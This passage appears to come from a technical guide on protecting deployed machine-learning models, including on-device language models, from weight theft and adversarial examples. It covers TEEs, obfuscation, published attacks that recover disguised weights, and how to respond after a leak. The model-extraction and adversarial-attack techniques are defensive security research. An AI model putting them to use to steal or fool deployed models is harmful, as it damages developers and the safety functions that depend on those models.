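3. For each kind of attacker, record what they know about the weights, architecture, preprocessing, threshold and other checks. Record how many queries they can send and whether they see scores, labels or only a delayed decision.
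4. Estimate what each attacker would gain from a full copy, and check whether a cheaper trick would achieve the same thing.
5. Choose the main assumption. Assume white-box access if the model is on users' devices, if customers hold copies, if a breach may have exposed it, or if a single leak would cause unacceptable harm. For other models on servers, black-box tests can guide the choice of defence, but a white-box test is still needed to show what a leak would cost.
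6. Run the tests for each attacker, and count an input as a failure if any attack on it succeeds.

| Attacker | Access to assume | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a few attempts | No copy and no useful answers | Cropping, blurring and similar tricks; transfer-based attacks from several public models |
| Customer with an account | Black-box | Query-based attacks using whatever the service returns, with enough queries for several accounts |
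| Someone who knows the public base model | Grey-box | Attacks made on the base and on surrogates fine-tuned from it |
| Device owner, insider or intruder with a copy | White-box | PGD adapted to the defence, plus all the tests above without a query limit |

For the white-box tests, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps to check that the attack's success rate no longer rises, and trying at least 10,000 random changes per input. They also recommend at least one attack that uses only labels, since hidden gradients can't affect it.

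The threat model should also state what would change it. A developer should assume white-box access if it decides to ship the model in an app, if the model's file turns up outside the company, if logs show an unexplained download, or if someone publishes a way to extract models from the same app framework or chip. It should repeat the black-box tests if someone releases a new public model for the same task or a query-based attack that needs far fewer queries.

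Evidence for assuming less access is harder to get. The absence of a known leak is weak evidence, since a theft can easily go unnoticed. It is better evidence if hired specialists tried to extract the model and failed, provided that the protection stopped them rather than a missing phone number or a short deadline. Even then, the result applies only to the copies they attacked and the methods they tried.

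## Keeping a model hidden on a device the attacker owns

Even a developer who tests a model as if attackers had a copy may want to make copying harder. A theft that takes months instead of minutes gives the developer time to replace the model, and some attackers will give up. But the device must be able to run the model, and its owner may control almost everything on it.

### Encrypting the file

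Encryption stops someone who only unpacks the app, and it adds little overhead because the app decrypts the file once, when it loads the model. If a phone decrypts one gigabyte per second, a 20-megabyte classifier takes 0.02 seconds and a four-gigabyte language model takes four seconds.

Encryption stops protecting the model once the app decrypts it into ordinary memory, although attackers cannot always recover it from there. An app that works offline must also store the key, or a way to produce it, on the phone.

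A developer can also tie the model to one app. MMGuard, a tool by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, changes a model so that it gives correct answers only with a key derived from the app's signature, which makes a copy of the file useless on its own. The tool worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's start-up. But the check runs in the app's own code, which the phone's owner can study and change.

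### Obfuscating the model

Obfuscation rewrites a model so that it gives the same answers but is harder to read. ModelObfuscator, for example, renames the model's parts, hides its weights inside program code, and adds unnecessary layers and connections. According to Huang, Zheng and colleagues, this slows the model by about 1%, uses about 20% more memory, and adds 3 to 60 megabytes to the app.

An attacker can get past ModelObfuscator by watching the app run. DynaMO, the same team's response, makes a change in one operation and cancels it in another. With DynaMO, an attack could extract 52.52% of the weights, down from 98.76%, and memory use rose by 28.1%.

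An attacker making adversarial examples may not need the original weights, though. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 6, and the obfuscated version multiplies it by 12 and then halves the result. Someone who reads the 12 has the wrong weight, but the slope is still 6. Two models that give the same output for every input also have the same gradient. An attacker who can load the whole obfuscated model into software that computes gradients can therefore attack it without undoing the obfuscation. Custom operations make this harder, as they did for the conversion tool REOM.

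### What the impossibility result covers

A perfect obfuscator would turn any program into one that reveals nothing beyond its answers. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no such obfuscator exists. Their proof uses two programs that share two long random numbers, a and b:

- Program C returns b if its input is a, and 0 for any other input.
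- Program D takes another program as its input and runs it on a. It returns 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who can only query these programs has to guess the value of *a*. If *a* is 128 bits long, a trillion guesses have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding it, so the attacker cannot tell *C* from a program that always returns 0.

An attacker who has the code can give C to D as input. D returns 1, which shows that C does not always return 0. Obfuscating C does not prevent this, because the obfuscated version must still return b on input a. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program that no method can perfectly obfuscate.

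This proves that no method can hide every program, but it leaves open whether a developer can hide a particular model. The proof relies on a program built to reveal its secret when given its own code as input, and an ordinary image classifier does nothing like that. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the result also covers a restricted class of circuits that resemble networks with a fixed number of layers, so neural networks are not exempt just because they are simpler than other programs.

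For some models, perfect obfuscation is possible but useless. An attacker can recover every weight of the 1,000-input filter described earlier through queries alone, so publishing the weights would reveal nothing more.

Barak and colleagues did not rule out a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, and researchers have since proposed ways to achieve it. It ensures that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same size and behaviour the developer started from. It does not guarantee that a model's weights stay hidden.

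### Running the whole model in a TEE

A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to protect the model instead of disguising it. Even someone with full control of the phone's operating system should be unable to read the TEE's memory. The model arrives encrypted, and only the TEE decrypts it. If the protection holds, the phone's owner has only black-box access.

How much a TEE slows a model down depends mainly on the hardware. TEEs on small devices often have no more than 128 megabytes of secure memory, whereas a language model with seven billion 16-bit weights needs 14 gigabytes. Some systems load a model in slices to fit it in, which takes time. Many TEEs also cannot use the graphics processor (GPU) or AI chip that would normally do most of the computation. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites slowdowns of up to 50 times, and *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025)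 reports an average of 112 times.

A TEE that can use the AI chip is much faster. *ASGARD* extends the protected area to a phone's AI chip and reports almost no slowdown. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) protects a whole language model with TrustZone, the TEE in many phones' Arm processors. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that the model took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce its first token and 1.3% to 4.9% longer for each later one.

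Most app developers cannot yet use such systems easily. Huang, Zheng and colleagues note that phones use many model formats, chips and security interfaces, and that no widely adopted software connects them. But a company that designs its own phone, car or camera can choose hardware and software that work together.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can fail through side channels, fault injection or flaws in its own software. The model's protection also depends on the surrounding system, as the readable key in Tesla's Hardware 4 showed.

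### Running part of the model in a TEE

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) says that partial protection is the mainstream approach for large language models because of the limits of full TEEs. Early versions kept a few sensitive layers in the TEE and left the rest readable. *No Privacy Left Outside*, by Zhang, Gong and colleagues, showed that these versions were vulnerable to model theft.

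Newer versions disguise the weights that leave the TEE. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying inputs by weights, so the TEE passes that work to the GPU and does the lighter steps itself. For each layer:

1. The TEE disguises the weights, for example by shuffling their columns and multiplying each column by a secret number.
2. It sends the disguised weights and the layer's input to the GPU. It can disguise the input too.
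3. The GPU multiplies them and returns the result.
4. The TEE undoes the disguise to get the correct result.
5. It carries out the remaining steps and prepares the input for the next layer.

Suppose a layer's input is (1, 2) and its weights form two columns, (3, 4) and (5, −1). The correct outputs are 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 and 1 × 5 + 2 × (−1) = 3. The TEE swaps the columns, then multiplies the new first column by 10 and the new second column by 2. The GPU receives (50, −10) and (6, 8) and returns 30 and 22. The TEE divides these by 10 and 2 to get 3 and 11, then swaps them back to recover the correct outputs.

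This saves the TEE a lot of computation. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the GPU does 589,824 multiplications for each input vector and the TEE does only 768 divisions. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights much better. But Zhou, Li and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) that removing the effect of those numbers would take the TEE as much computation as the original multiplication. Designers therefore disguise the weights in simpler ways.

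### Matching disguised weights to a public model

Shuffling and scaling don't change a column's direction, which depends only on the ratios between its weights. The disguised column (50, −10) points in the same direction as the secret column (5, −1). This helps an attacker if the developer fine-tuned a public model, because fine-tuning barely changes most columns' directions.

Suppose the columns of the public model were (3.1, 3.9) and (4.9, −1.1). The cosine between two columns is 1 if they point in the same direction. The disguised column (50, −10) has a cosine of 0.46 with the first public column and 0.9997 with the second, so it must have come from the second. It is about 10.15 times as long as that public column, and dividing it by 10.15 gives (4.93, −0.99), which is close to the secret weights.

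Wang, Dong and colleagues call this attack ArrowMatch. In the models they measured, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between a private column and its public original averaged 0.0006. The distance to the next-closest public column averaged 0.80, so the attack rarely matched a column to the wrong original.

Researchers tested ArrowMatch against five published disguises, on image and language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. It matched more than 99% of the columns in every case they checked. They then corrected the column lengths by briefly training each copy on less than 1% as much data as the developer had used.

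On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, copies of one image classifier made from its disguised weights were 86.8% to 89.9% accurate. An attacker with the undisguised weights reached 92.8%, while one with only the public model and the same small amount of data reached 44.1%. One of the five disguises included training the private model to differ from the public one, but too much difference would have made the private model less accurate.

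The attack needs the public original, so it does not work in this form on a model that the developer trained from scratch.

### Disguises that change the direction

Wang, Dong and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds multiples of a secret column to all the others, changing their directions. When ArrowMatch attacked models protected by ArrowCloak, its copies were on average only 10% more accurate than copies made without the disguised weights. A language model with 1.5 billion weights took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, 4.3 seconds with the work divided the same way but without a disguise, and 23.3 seconds when run entirely inside the TEE.

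In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues broke ArrowCloak. They showed that the disguises in seven published schemes combine at most four operations:

- shuffling columns
- scaling columns
- changing a small share of the individual weights
- adding multiples of a few secret columns

Each of these leaves most of the information about a column's direction intact. For instance, adding a multiple of one secret column to a column of 768 weights changes it along only one of 768 independent directions, so an attacker who works out which one can still use the other 767.

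Many schemes change their secret numbers regularly so that an attacker cannot gradually collect enough information to undo the disguise. Zhou, Li and colleagues found that these changes can make the attack easier. Each change gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights, and what the secret columns hide in one version may be visible in another. Their attack compares several versions to remove the secret columns, matches the result to the public model, and then briefly trains the copy.

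They tested five published schemes on ten combinations of model and task, running each test once. Copies of models protected by ArrowCloak averaged 90.3% accuracy, and copies of those protected by LoRO averaged 90.6%. An attacker with the undisguised weights averaged 91.1%, and one without any private weights averaged 62.5%. LoRO had looked like a good compromise because it slowed models by a factor of only 1.49.

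Zhou, Li and colleagues then proposed a disguise that mixes both rows and columns. It reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62%, about what an attacker could achieve without the disguised weights. But they tested it only against their existing attack, not one designed to defeat it, and they do not claim it is secure in general. In their prototype, one block of a small language model took 903 milliseconds, of which the GPU's calculations took less than five. Disguising data, moving it and recovering the results took up the rest. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same trade-off in earlier schemes, which were either slow or insecure.

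Neither *Game of Arrows* nor the September study tested adversarial examples. A copy with nearly correct weights should still be a very good surrogate for making them, since Qaiss and colleagues fooled the original model with examples made on less exact copies from their side-channel simulations.

Another approach, TEESlice, adds small private components to a public model and keeps only those components in the TEE. This protects what the developer trained, but an attacker can still make adversarial examples on the public model. Communication with the TEE can also be slow. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping every private component in the TEE caused too much delay, so it protects only the most sensitive ones.

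### Keeping part of the model on a server

A developer can run a model's first layers on the phone and the rest on a server. The phone's owner then never receives the server's weights, even in disguised form, and the developer can limit queries, keep logs and replace the server's part at any time. The phone also needs less memory.

The main drawbacks are delay and dependence on a network. If a round trip to the server takes 50 milliseconds, a camera app that handles 30 images a second cannot wait for each answer, because it has only 33 milliseconds per image. The app also stops working offline unless it has a second model to fall back on.

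The attacker can also send the server numbers that did not come from a real photograph. Suppose the server holds only a linear last layer, which takes 1,000 features from the phone and returns a score for each label. The attacker can recover that layer with 1,001 suitable queries, as with the filter. Since the rest of the model is on the phone, the attacker then has white-box access. The developer should therefore keep more than the last layer on the server and return only the top label.

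Sending features instead of photographs does not guarantee privacy either, because Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that reconstructed recognizable images from the output of a network's 42nd convolutional layer. They also describe HybridTEE, which runs the sensitive part of a model in a TEE on the phone and the rest in a TEE on a server. This reduces the load on the phone, but the phone's owner still holds the part the developer most wants to protect.

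### Unlimited queries

Hiding the weights perfectly would still leave the device's owner with black-box access. Wang, Dong and colleagues treat limiting attackers to that access as the best that protection on a device can achieve. *MirageNet* (2026), another scheme that disguises weights, likewise aims to leave attackers no way to copy a model except through its answers.

The owner can also query a disconnected device without limit, which no online service allows. The table shows how long three of the attacks described earlier would take for one image. The assumed query rates are 1,000 a day for the online service, 50 a second for an ordinary phone, and one a second for a slow TEE.

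| Attack | Queries | Online service | Phone | Slow TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS, using labels only | 328 | Less than a day | 7 seconds | 5.5 minutes |
| Ten-step attack on a CIFAR-10 image | 61,440 | 61 days | 20 minutes | 17 hours |
| Ten-step attack on a 224 by 224 image | About 3 million | 8 years | 17 hours | 35 days |

Returning only labels would block the two ten-step attacks, which need scores, but not RayS. Slowing the model delays the attacker but also inconveniences ordinary users. In principle, a TEE could count queries and stop answering after a set number, if the device's owner cannot reset the counter. This might work for an identity check that people use a few times a day, but not for a camera that needs thousands of answers an hour. An attacker can also get round a counter by buying several devices.

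### Choosing a protection

Most published tests measure protection against theft. Of the 44 defence papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about two thirds mainly protected the developer's intellectual property, and none addressed adversarial attacks. A developer worried about adversarial examples should therefore test for them separately, even if a scheme has done well against copying.

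The right protection depends on who controls the hardware, whether the device has a network connection, and whether the developer started from a public model.

| Deployment | Suitable protection | What to assume when testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app with a model of modest value | Encrypt the file and obfuscate the model | A skilled attacker will get a copy |
| App with a model fine-tuned from a public one | The same, and retrain more of the public model if there is enough data | The attacker has the public model and may get the rest |
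| Phone, car or camera whose maker controls the hardware | Full TEE with access to the AI chip | Unlimited queries, and white-box access if the TEE fails |
| Large language model on devices without such a TEE | Keep it on a server; use partial TEE protection only to delay theft | The attacker may obtain a nearly exact copy of anything on the device |
| Identity or fraud check with a network connection | Make the final decision on a server | Black-box access to the server and white-box access to the app |
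| Safety function that must work offline | Full TEE if available, and a model trained to resist white-box attacks | White-box access |

Combining protections helps most when they fail in different ways, as encryption on the phone and a separate check on a server do.

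## What to do after a model has leaked

A company can't take back a leaked model, but it can make the copy less useful by replacing the model it runs. The attacker's copy then no longer matches the deployed model exactly, though it is usually still a very good surrogate.

### The order of work

1. Establish what got out. Besides the weights, the attacker may have the preprocessing code, the threshold, the training data, any detector that runs beside the model, and spare versions from the same server.
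2. Assume white-box attacks from the earliest date on which the theft could have happened, which may be months before anyone noticed it. Recheck the model's most important decisions since then.
3. Add checks outside the model.
4. Close the route that the attacker used, or the replacement may leak the same way.
5. Prepare a replacement and test it with attacks made on the leaked copy.
6. Deploy the replacement, and keep the leaked version offline for later tests.

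The outside checks come before the replacement because a bank can start sending large transfers to a person for review on the same day, whereas training a new model may take weeks. If attacks succeed 95% of the time against the leaked model and a separate check catches 70% of the successful ones, the overall success rate falls to 28.5%. The check must not have leaked along with the model, which rules out a detector on the breached server. The second, secret hash that Apple planned to run on its servers would qualify.

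All of this depends on noticing the leak. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) consider that realistic in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, because intrusion-detection systems and file logs can reveal a theft and investigators can trace harmful decisions back to the model. But a theft from exposed storage or a customer's phone may leave no such record. To limit the harm from undetected thefts, a company can replace its model on a schedule. If it does so every three months, a copy stolen at a random time matches the live model for six weeks on average, compared with six months if it does so yearly.

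### Why retraining may not be enough

A replacement model usually has the same architecture, pretraining and training data as the leaked one. Sharing each of these made adversarial examples more likely to transfer between the deepfake detectors. New training data might help, but some companies can't get any. Shan and colleagues cite a set of about 10,000 skin images that took 20 years to collect.

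Ding and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. If A₁ is the region of inputs that fool the old model and A₂ is the region that fools the new one, the share of attacks that carry over is

area(A₁ ∩ A₂) / area(A₁)

A new model therefore helps only if it has different weak points. Ding and colleagues analyze this for a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws its boundary as far as possible from the training examples of both classes. Only one boundary does this, so changing the random starting weights or the order of the training data produces the same model, and every attack on the old model also works on the new one. Neural networks trained on the same data differ from run to run, but their boundaries tend to be similar.

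Google has replaced one exposed model in Gmail with a version designed to resist attacks developed on other models. Gmail uses the model, called Magika, to identify the type of each attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran it with the same weights, so attackers had white-box access without stealing anything. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled Magika 90% of the time. The replacement relies on Google keeping a small set of secrets. Even a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes fools it only 20% of the time.

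How the leaked model was trained also matters. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 architectures and found that adversarial examples transferred better when they came from adversarially trained models. If a company leaks such a model, attacks developed on it may therefore be more likely to work on its replacement.

### Attacks on changed versions of a driving model

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which a car drives ahead of a self-driving car and shows patterns on a rear screen to steer it away from its planned route. The team made the patterns using one version of a driving model called TCP and tested them on two other versions in a simulator. Both had a different-sized planning component and altered output layers, and one had also been trained further on another set of driving data.

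With the first of these versions, the car followed the attacker's route to the end on all four test routes. With the retrained version, it covered 79% to 100% of the route. The car's steering changed in the intended direction after 73% to 100% of pattern changes with the first version and 71% to 76% with the retrained one. Retraining seems to have weakened the attack slightly without stopping it.

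The test covered only four routes, and all the versions used the same type of image network. The attacker could also show any pattern on the screen and was not limited to small perturbations. The result is still a warning to carmakers that a software update may not stop an attack developed on the previous version.

Filtering the camera image helped only partly. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues added a filter that smooths areas with unusually sharp detail, and the attack fully succeeded on 9 of 14 routes, down from 13. But on four of the other five, the car still covered 98% to 99% of the attacker's route. Sun and colleagues suggest that future defences compare the camera image with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors. A car that checks its position against its planned route could detect the diversion even if the attack fools its driving model.

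### How Neo recognizes attacks from a leaked model

Shan and colleagues designed a system called Neo for companies that suffer a server breach. Many attacks built on the leaked model will also work on its replacement, so Neo tries to detect them.

1. For each label, create a group of unrelated images with an image generator and add them to the training data under that label. A classifier of animals might, for example, learn to label certain pictures of stop signs as cats. These images are the hidden data.
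2. Train each version of the model from scratch on the ordinary data and its own hidden data.
3. When a version leaks, replace it with another version and put the leaked one in a filter.
4. Run each input through the new version and every leaked version.
5. Reject the input if any leaked version is much more confident than the new one in the label that the new one chose.

The filter measures confidence with the loss, which here is −ln(p), where p is the probability that a version gives to the label. For an input x that the new version labels y, it calculates

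Δ(x) = max over leaked versions j of [ L_new(x, y) − L_j(x, y) ]

and rejects the input if Δ(x) reaches a threshold.

This works because an attacker usually keeps improving an adversarial example until the leaked version gives the wrong label a probability near 100%, so the example fits that version too closely. Suppose the leaked version gives the wrong label 99.9% and the new version gives it 20%, which can still be the highest of ten probabilities. The losses are about 0.001 and 1.61, so the difference between them, Δ, is about 1.61. For an ordinary photograph whose label gets 98% and 97%, Δ is only about 0.01. In tests on CIFAR-10, Δ stayed below 0.5 for ordinary images and was about 1.62 for PGD examples after one leak.

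Shan and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter rejected 5% of ordinary inputs. At that rate, a service that handles a million ordinary inputs a day would have 50,000 false alarms daily. A company would probably need to send flagged inputs to another check instead of refusing them.

### How many leaks Neo survived

The team tested Neo on four image-recognition tasks with three white-box attacks, each designed to produce a chosen wrong label. Without the filter, an average of 86.6% of the adversarial examples also worked on the next version, despite its different hidden data. After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of them.

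An attacker who steals several versions of the model can make an example that fools them all, and such an example fits each version less closely. After seven leaks on CIFAR-10, Δ for PGD examples had fallen to 0.60, and the filter caught 81% of them.

Shan and colleagues counted how many leaks Neo could withstand before attacks on the next version succeeded more than 20% of the time. The average was between 7.1 and 10.9, depending on the task and attack. It fell to about four if the filter was not allowed to reject any ordinary inputs. They say in the introduction that earlier methods, which train a set of models to have different weaknesses, withstood fewer than one leak, but their detailed results for these methods range from 0.1 to 1.8.

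Neo did better against the more powerful attacks because those attacks produced examples that fitted the leaked versions more closely. An attacker who knows this can aim for a less confident wrong answer. The team therefore tested seven attacks designed to get past Neo. They assumed the attacker knew how Neo worked and had 10% of the original training data and everything on the breached server, including the filter.

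Less confident examples got past the filter more often but carried over less often. In one such attack, fewer than 36% carried over and 37% of those escaped the filter, so at most about 13% succeeded. The most damaging attack tried to make the leaked model forget its hidden data and then trained it on new hidden data. On CIFAR-10, this cut the number of leaks survived from 7.1 to 5.4.

Neo also depends on several assumptions about the company and the attacker:

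- The company notices each breach.
- It keeps the training data and hidden data on a separate, offline server.
- The attacker can send only a few queries to the new version.
- The attacker can't get a very similar model elsewhere.

The last assumption fails for many models fine-tuned from public ones. Neo's filter flags inputs that fit a leaked version too closely, so it may miss an adversarial example made on the public base model.

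The filter also gets slower with every leak because it has to run all the leaked versions. For an ImageNet photograph, processing time rose from 13 to 91 milliseconds after seven leaks, although a company could run the versions in parallel. Since the server holds every earlier version, a new intruder can steal them all at once.

### Choosing versions that differ more

The most direct later challenge to Neo comes from Ding and colleagues, who include some of Neo's designers. They found that as more versions leak, the filter becomes less effective, while about 90% of attacks still carry over. Neo chooses its hidden data at random, and versions made this way can share many weaknesses.

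One proposal is for the company to train 50 versions of its model, each with different hidden data. After each leak, the company makes adversarial examples against all the leaked versions, tries them on the unused ones, and deploys the version that they fool least often.

On CIFAR-10, an attacker with one earlier version fooled a later one 19% of the time on average. An attacker who had stolen seven versions fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time, or 22.5% when the company also used Neo's filter. Choosing versions carefully is therefore not enough after many leaks, but it makes the filter much more useful. The versions averaged 91.4% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 92.1% for a model without hidden data.

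The main drawback is having to train 50 models, which took too much compute for the team to try on ImageNet. But a company that trains even a few spares in advance can replace a leaked model immediately, without shutting down the service or leaving the leaked model running. It has to store the spares away from the live server, or they may leak too.

Neither paper settles how well these defences work. Shan and colleagues expect that someone could design stronger attacks on Neo, and other defences, such as ArrowCloak, did well in their designers' tests before outside researchers broke them.

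### Testing the replacement

A test of the replacement model should show whether the leak still gives the attacker an advantage. Adversarial examples made using public models may already fool the replacement some of the time, so a success rate of zero is not a realistic goal. If examples made using the leaked copy fool the replacement 40% of the time and the best examples from public models fool it 10% of the time, the leak still adds 30 percentage points to the attacker's success rate.

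Testers should make adversarial examples on each leaked version separately and on all of them together. They should also use methods designed for transfer, because basic PGD could make the replacement look safer than it is.

A company that picks the best of many candidates should test the winner again with new examples, preferably from a different attack, because the winner may just have been lucky. Suppose 50 candidates are equally good and attacks fool each of them 20% of the time. In a test with 1,000 examples, the measured rate varies by about 1.3 percentage points from one candidate to another, and the lowest of the 50 measured rates will typically be about 17%.

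### Giving each device a different model

A manufacturer can also prepare for a leak by giving each device a slightly different version of the model. Zhang and colleagues propose a method for this called Boundary-aware Model Obfuscation (BMO). It is meant to resist cross-node attacks, in which an attacker uses a model copied from one device to attack all the others.

BMO treats each row of weights in a layer as an arrow with a length and a direction. The length is

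m = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

and the direction is the row divided by m. The method then works as follows.

1. Separate each row into its length and direction.
2. Add random noise to the largest numbers in the direction.
3. Rescale the new direction to length 1.
4. Multiply it by the original length.

For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding noise of (0.1, −0.1) to the direction gives (0.7, 0.7), and rescaling that to length 1 gives about (0.707, 0.707). Multiplying by 5 gives new weights of about (3.54, 3.54). Zhang and colleagues argue that the directions largely determine the exact shape of the boundary between labels, while the lengths help preserve the answers for ordinary inputs. The method needs no retraining, so a manufacturer can cheaply produce a new version for each device.

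BMO resisted 68.68% of cross-node attacks on average, compared with 22.32% for the best existing defence in the comparison. BMO lowered accuracy by 1.08 percentage points, to 97.54%. These tests counted an attack as successful only if it produced the specific wrong label the attacker had chosen, so BMO may protect less against attackers who will accept any wrong label.

About 31% of the attacks still worked. If an attacker can try three different examples on a device, and each independently has a 31% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 67%.

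Protection was weaker on harder images. In further tests with up to six types of model, BMO resisted 62% to 90% of attacks on handwritten digits, 35% to 61% on CIFAR-10 and 39% to 62% on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 2.1 to 3.3 percentage points in these tests.

### An attacker who collects many copies

An attacker who extracts the model from several devices can average the weights. If each copy consists of the original weights plus independent noise of size σ, the noise in the average of n copies is

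σ / √n

Averaging four copies halves the noise, and averaging 100 cuts it to a tenth. These figures are only approximate for BMO because of the rescaling, but every copy keeps the original lengths, so the attacker only has to estimate the directions. Getting 100 copies might take 100 free downloads for a phone app, but could require breaking into 100 cars if the model runs in a car.

The attacker may not need that many. The difference between the averaged model and the model on a new device has a size of about

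σ × √(1 + 1/n)

This distance is 1.41σ with one copy, 1.12σ with four and 1.005σ with 100. The limit is σ, the distance between the original model and each device, so four copies bring the attacker more than two thirds of the way there from 1.41σ.

Zhang and colleagues tested that limit by giving the attacker the original model. BMO then resisted at most 45.99% of attacks, even with the strongest noise they tried. With the same noise, it resisted 89.33% of attacks from someone who had only one device's copy.

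This also limits what BMO can do after a leak. If every device had the same model, the leaked copy is the original, so adding noise to it for each device would leave the attacker in the strongest position. The manufacturer would have to train a new original, keep it off all devices, and make each device's version from that.

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) looked more directly at attackers who pool copies. It proposed selling each buyer a different version of a model. Each version contains an added component, called an attractor, that misleads an attacker's search in a different way. The paper also presented an attack that combines several copies, much as someone might remove a watermark by comparing marked versions of a picture.

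In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) found that the success rate of attacks on this scheme rose steadily with the number of copies. When they varied the attractor's strength with an input's distance from the boundary between labels, the success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.3% to 95.1%. For a second attack, tested with up to ten copies, they could not tell whether the success rate was levelling off or still rising slowly.

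Both papers mainly consider buyers who can query their copies but can't read them. An attacker who can read a phone app's files might find the attractor and remove it, leaving the original model.

### Devices that cannot receive updates

If a manufacturer can't update a device, the leaked copy will match the device's model exactly for as long as the device is in use. Even when it can, some owners install updates late or never. Suppose a replacement model cuts the success rate of attacks from 95% to 20%, and 60% of devices have installed it. The average success rate is still 50%, and an attacker who can choose a device will look for one that still runs the old model. If the devices need an online service, the manufacturer can refuse connections from those that haven't been updated.

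An update also gives the new model to every device owner, so it helps only until someone extracts that model too. This may not take long if the original attack used a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code, which a software update can't repair. Neo is also a poor fit for such devices because its filter would have to run there, and the owner could copy the new version along with the leaked ones and make examples that fool the model and pass the filter.

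For a device that works offline and can't receive updates, the remaining options are outside the model. The owner of a door lock that uses face recognition can also require a card or code. A factory can put a barrier around a robot or limit its speed with a separate controller. If these measures aren't enough, the manufacturer may have to recall the device or tell owners to stop using the function that depends on the model. A manufacturer that expects this problem can build in a physical switch that turns that function off.
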